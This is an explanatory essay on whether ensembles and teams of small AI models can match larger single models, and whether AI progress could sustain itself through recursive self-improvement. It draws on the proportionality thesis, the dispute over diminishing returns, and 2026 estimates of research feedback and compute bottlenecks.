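An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter networks already had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single network of any size. One explanation the researchers cite is that a single network tends to learn only some of the features useful for prediction, while separately trained networks learn different ones. The members still have to be large enough, because ensembles of 150-million-parameter networks levelled off at a loss above 3.43, and no number of them would match the best single network.

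Several small networks learned better from scarce text, but one small network could then be trained to hold most of what they had learned. Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter network on a mixture of the original text and text written by an ensemble of eight. It kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth of the parameters. Its loss of 3.36 was also below the estimated limit for one network trained in the ordinary way.

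Larger networks still have the advantage in more ordinary conditions. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared single networks with ensembles of two or three, matching either total parameters or training compute. Most ensembles had a higher loss than the larger network, though the gap generally shrank as the networks grew.

An ensemble's loss equals the average loss of its members minus a measure of their disagreement. An ensemble therefore beats a larger network only if this disagreement reduces loss by more than enlarging one member would.

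As models grow, the disagreement between them shrinks more slowly than the excess loss that remains after averaging. In one family of open models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found exponents of 0.162 for disagreement and 0.240 for the remaining excess loss, so a tenfold increase in parameters cuts them by 31 and 42 percent respectively. If these trends continue, ensembles should overtake larger networks beyond some size. Some ensembles already did so on specialised material such as music or chess games. For ordinary text, the prediction is mostly an extrapolation, and the crossover size depends on an uncertain estimate of the irreducible loss.

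The two studies don't conflict, because Kim, Kotha and colleagues reused a small amount of text many times. A builder with plenty of fresh text still has good reason to train one larger network. That could change, since Kim and Kotha's paper cites estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by only 3 percent while the compute used for training on text grows fourfold.

Ensembles also need networks that were trained separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that sharing the first half of training removes about 63 percent of the disagreement between networks. A hundred copies of one finished model are a poor substitute for an ensemble because they share all of their training and can differ only through chance and the input each one receives.

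### Conditions that favour each side

A program that can score answers matters most for the small models. Without one, someone would have to choose among the ten Qwen teams without knowing which had done best. On the node classification task, a random choice would score 79.0 on average instead of 95.1. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent scored 83.0 and cost far less than ten teams. On most of the tasks, the program also gave agents feedback while they worked, so part of the benefit came before the final choice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best team without such a program would be a separate problem.

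The task must also be within the small model's reach. Suppose a large model solves a problem in 20 percent of attempts, and each attempt costs ten times as much as one by a small model. If attempts are independent and a program checks them, ten attempts by the large model succeed at least once 89 percent of the time. The same money buys 100 attempts by the small model:

| Small model's success rate per attempt | Chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds |
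|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% |
| 2.2% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0% | 0% |

The small model can be one-ninth as reliable and still do as well for the same money. But extra copies don't help if the small model can't do one of the steps. On one of the 12 tasks, a test of breaking into a web browser that is scored out of 16, the best of ten Qwen teams scored 7. The best separate agents running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model, scored 16.

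Independent errors help with a checker as well as in a vote, because one failed attempt then doesn't make the next much more likely to fail. If copies of a small model all fail on the same half of a set of problems, a million attempts can solve at most the other half. Using differently trained models can reduce this problem, but adding weak ones may lower the score. In the Llama experiments, a group of three large and two small models scored 67.5 percent, while a group of only three large models scored 70.1 percent.

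Work that can be split into separate parts also favours the small models. Teams helped most on the proof task, which consists of many statements to prove. An agent that proves one can post the result for its teammates to use. On strictly sequential tasks, a larger model that makes fewer errors per step has the advantage.

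## If single models stopped growing, would AI progress stop?

AI progress would probably continue even if single models stopped growing, because developers could still improve their training, run them faster and run more copies of them. AI systems could help with all of this, because designing AI is intellectual work. Whether progress sped up or faded would depend on how much each improvement contributed to the next. In the main published estimate of 2026, that contribution is too low for AI progress to keep accelerating on its own, but changing a few uncertain numbers could reverse the result.

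### Speed, numbers and quality

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, however long they take.

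A size limit directly affects only the third form, and only to the extent that quality comes from size rather than design. It doesn't prevent a speed superintelligence, since a smaller network produces each token faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares estimate in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. Transistors switch billions of times a second, at least ten million times as often as neurons, which fire at most about a hundred times a second. Yudkowsky and Soares reach 10,000 by allowing a thousand switches in sequence to do the work of one neural pulse.

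Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration of what physics allows, not a prediction. Today's language models are much slower than that because their chips spend time moving data. The 550 tokens per second calculated earlier for one large model is about 180 times the rate of human speech.

A size limit doesn't prevent a collective superintelligence either, because an operator can keep adding copies. But *Collective superintelligence*, by Leo and Pablo, sets a high standard for one. It must vastly outperform any current cognitive system, including large companies and whole scientific communities, across many fields.

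Bostrom argues that the three forms of superintelligence could eventually do the same things, because each could build the others. His argument might fail if networks had a maximum size. If a task needed a larger network, no number of fast copies could build one, and they would have to break the task into smaller steps.

For some forecasts, it matters little whether the work comes from one mind or many. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky writes that a hundred agents have the same practical consequences as a single agent if they pursue goals equally coherently. But he also notes that minds can combine badly. In the chess game Kasparov versus the World, Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online. Yudkowsky blames the low bandwidth of human speech, a limit that would slow copies of an AI much less. But the experiments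 with agent teams showed that copies help mainly when they can divide a task or check the results.

### Does a more intelligent designer make a proportionally better design?

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

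This depends on an assumption that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how it could fail, a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The gains would never stop, but together they would raise intelligence by only about 21 percent.

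In a simple model of AI progress, the first generation gains 10 points on some scale, and each later generation gains r times as much as the one before. If r is below 1, the total gain can never exceed 10/(1 − r).

| r | Total gain after 5 generations | After 10 | After 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 65 | 88 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 200 | none |
| 1.2 | 74 | 260 | 1,867 | none |

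If we count each gain in doublings, Ramez Naam's series of AIs in the first section has r = 0.5, with gains of half a doubling, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on.

Faster generations don't change these limits. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" in which each generation of AI designers runs twice as fast as the last. If the first generation takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and infinitely many generations fit into four years. Physics would stop the speedup before it became infinite. If r were 0.5, the gains would still add up to 20 points, but they would arrive sooner.

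Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious objection of this kind, but he finds the proportionality thesis plausible. He notes that Alan Turing's modest advantage in ability over an average person was enough for him to invent the computer, while the average person invents nothing important. This example supports the thesis only weakly, because Turing built on the work of many others and most people of similar ability invented nothing comparable.

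The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the argument. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design. Chalmers listed a weak link between the two as a way the thesis could fail. Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence and needs only some ability that amplifies itself, such as programming. The importance of an explosion in programming ability would then depend on the other abilities that came with it.

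### The dispute over returns

François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, thinks the gains would shrink. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he argues that science advances at a steady rate even though the number of scientists grows exponentially and each generation builds on earlier results. He concludes a self-improving AI would stagnate in the same way. In a 2017 essay, he added that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. He also argued that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them, which is similar to the argument about connections.

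Yudkowsky accepts that recent scientific progress has been roughly steady, but he blames human institutions and doesn't expect a single unified agent to have the same problem. Another explanation is that earlier scientists made the easier discoveries. In a comment under *Superintelligence 5*, a physicist who works on graphene says the field's simple experiments soon gave way to far more difficult ones. A fast AI would avoid the institutional problems but still face harder experiments.

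Yudkowsky answers the point about coordination by asking why it doesn't also prove that people can't be much more intelligent than chimpanzees. The comparison shows that coordination doesn't stop all progress at the level of an ape, but not that coordination problems stay small in much larger systems.

He also points to the evolution of the brain, which he discusses at more length in his 2013 paper on returns to cognitive investment. Natural selection enlarges a brain only while the benefit of extra tissue outweighs the food and other resources it uses. Human ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, so Yudkowsky infers that the benefit of each addition was rising, presumably because the brain's design was improving too. The inference is reasonable but uncertain, because a richer diet could also have made a larger brain easier to support, and the benefit that matters in natural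 selection is surviving offspring, not the ability to design minds.

His most concrete estimates imply diminishing returns. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might be 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for experiments. If their computers were a thousand times faster but they thought at the same speed, he would expect progress to be at most five times faster. Expressed as power laws, these estimates have exponents of about 0.57 and 0.23. Both sides therefore accept that returns diminish, but disagree about how much progress that leaves.

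### How strong is the feedback in 2026?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate something close to r from data. They call AI progress self-sustaining if it would keep accelerating with no further growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score introduced earlier. Their calculation follows one extra point around a loop:

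1. A model that scores one point higher makes research x percent more productive.
2. Training methods then become about x percent more efficient. This assumes that efficiency grows in proportion to research effort, since each has roughly tripled every year.
3. Each 1 percent gain in efficiency has the same effect as 1 percent more training compute, which adds about 0.065 points.

The original point therefore leads to another 0.065 × x points. That equals a full point when x is about 15, so progress sustains itself only if each point makes research at least about 15 percent more productive.

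The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI clearly made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If each of the 16 points raised productivity by 9 percent, the total increase would be about fourfold, so x is about 9 and r is about 0.6.

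With an r of 0.6, progress continues for as long as outside inputs keep growing. Each point from more chips or better data leads to further gains of about 0.6 points, then 0.3 and so on, for a total of a little over two.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so total output rises by less than staff productivity. But they may underestimate how quickly training methods improve. They use a factor of 3 a year but cite another estimate of 10, and the central estimate by Ho and colleagues was about 6. The next table repeats the calculation with these values, still assuming that research effort triples each year. The twofold row uses the top of the range that technical workers reported in a 2026 survey by METR.

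| Productivity gain over the 16 points | r if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Fourfold | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Most of these values are below 1, but one is above, so the finding that progress is not yet self-sustaining is tentative. Research effort may also have grown faster than assumed, which would lower every value. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

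Cunningham and colleagues think r is rising. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points could hide a stronger effect from the most recent ones. Naam was more sceptical, writing in September 2026 that the data showed no lasting acceleration. The best score on Epoch's index has risen steadily since 2024, which supports his view, although the index might not yet reflect a rise in r during the past few months.

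### What AI companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that public tests can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, so the best evidence must come from inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite two of its findings. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on deciding what to do next in a project, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

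In September 2026 Anthropic also reported that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures.

These figures measure activity, which can grow much faster than results. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast. Amdahl's law describes this limit on the total gain from speeding up one part of a process. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

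Automating research is also different from accelerating it. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Even with such a system, the gains would shrink from one generation to the next if r were below 1.

### If training compute stopped growing too

If the number of connections were capped, developers could still train the same network on more text or give it more practice. A cap on training compute would be more restrictive, because better methods may need more compute to be useful. A study by Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that methods for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

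Two formulas show why this matters. Let C be capability, A the efficiency of the training methods and T the training compute. The usual assumption is:

C = A × T

Under this formula, better methods can replace compute without limit. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here, better methods help only until A equals T. If T stays at 10 and A rises from 4 to 10, capability rises from 40 to 100. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 100. A fixed supply of compute would therefore cap capability, however well AI systems did research.

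The truth is probably somewhere in between. Models with a fixed number of parameters have improved rapidly, as the densing law showed, though much of that improvement required more training. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because growing compute gave them reason to look for them. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale.

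AI may also speed up only some parts of research. Suppose a training run splits its compute evenly between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute to 55 percent of the original, and eliminating it cuts the total only to 50 percent. Progress would accelerate briefly and then stall unless AI could improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and it could easily look like the start of an explosion.

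### Physical limits and slow experience

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the laws of physics allow minds far more capable than any human. Chalmers agrees that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach an upper limit. They are probably right, but we can infer little from a distant limit about how quickly anyone can approach it. Yudkowsky warns against the opposite mistake of treating a process as harmless because it must stop somewhere, since even a supernova has a maximum temperature and is still dangerous.

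Progress could slow long before physics or the size of one network limited it. Experiments take compute, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research compute in 2024 on work other than final training runs. A million copies of a researcher would have to share the available compute. High-quality data may also run short, and the economy may not grow fast enough to pay for ever more hardware.

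Reed (2026) further objects in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence. Reed argues that a system can't learn to solve problems without access to them, and that it can get this access only through slow, expensive experience in the real world. An AI inside a data centre might then become excellent at programming without learning to run a hospital.

Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that played Go against itself for three days and became far stronger than any human player. He sees no reason why a more general system could not learn to reason and do science in a similar way. But Go has exact rules, so a computer can play millions of games and score every one. In many other fields, a result takes months and people may disagree about whether it is good.

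Cunningham and colleagues similarly think AI is more likely to accelerate first in areas where a computer can check the answers, such as software and mathematics, than in all fields at once. That progress might still spread to other fields. They describe, for instance, a narrow research system that discovers how to make models learn from far fewer examples, which would also reduce the amount of real-world experience that Reed considers necessary.
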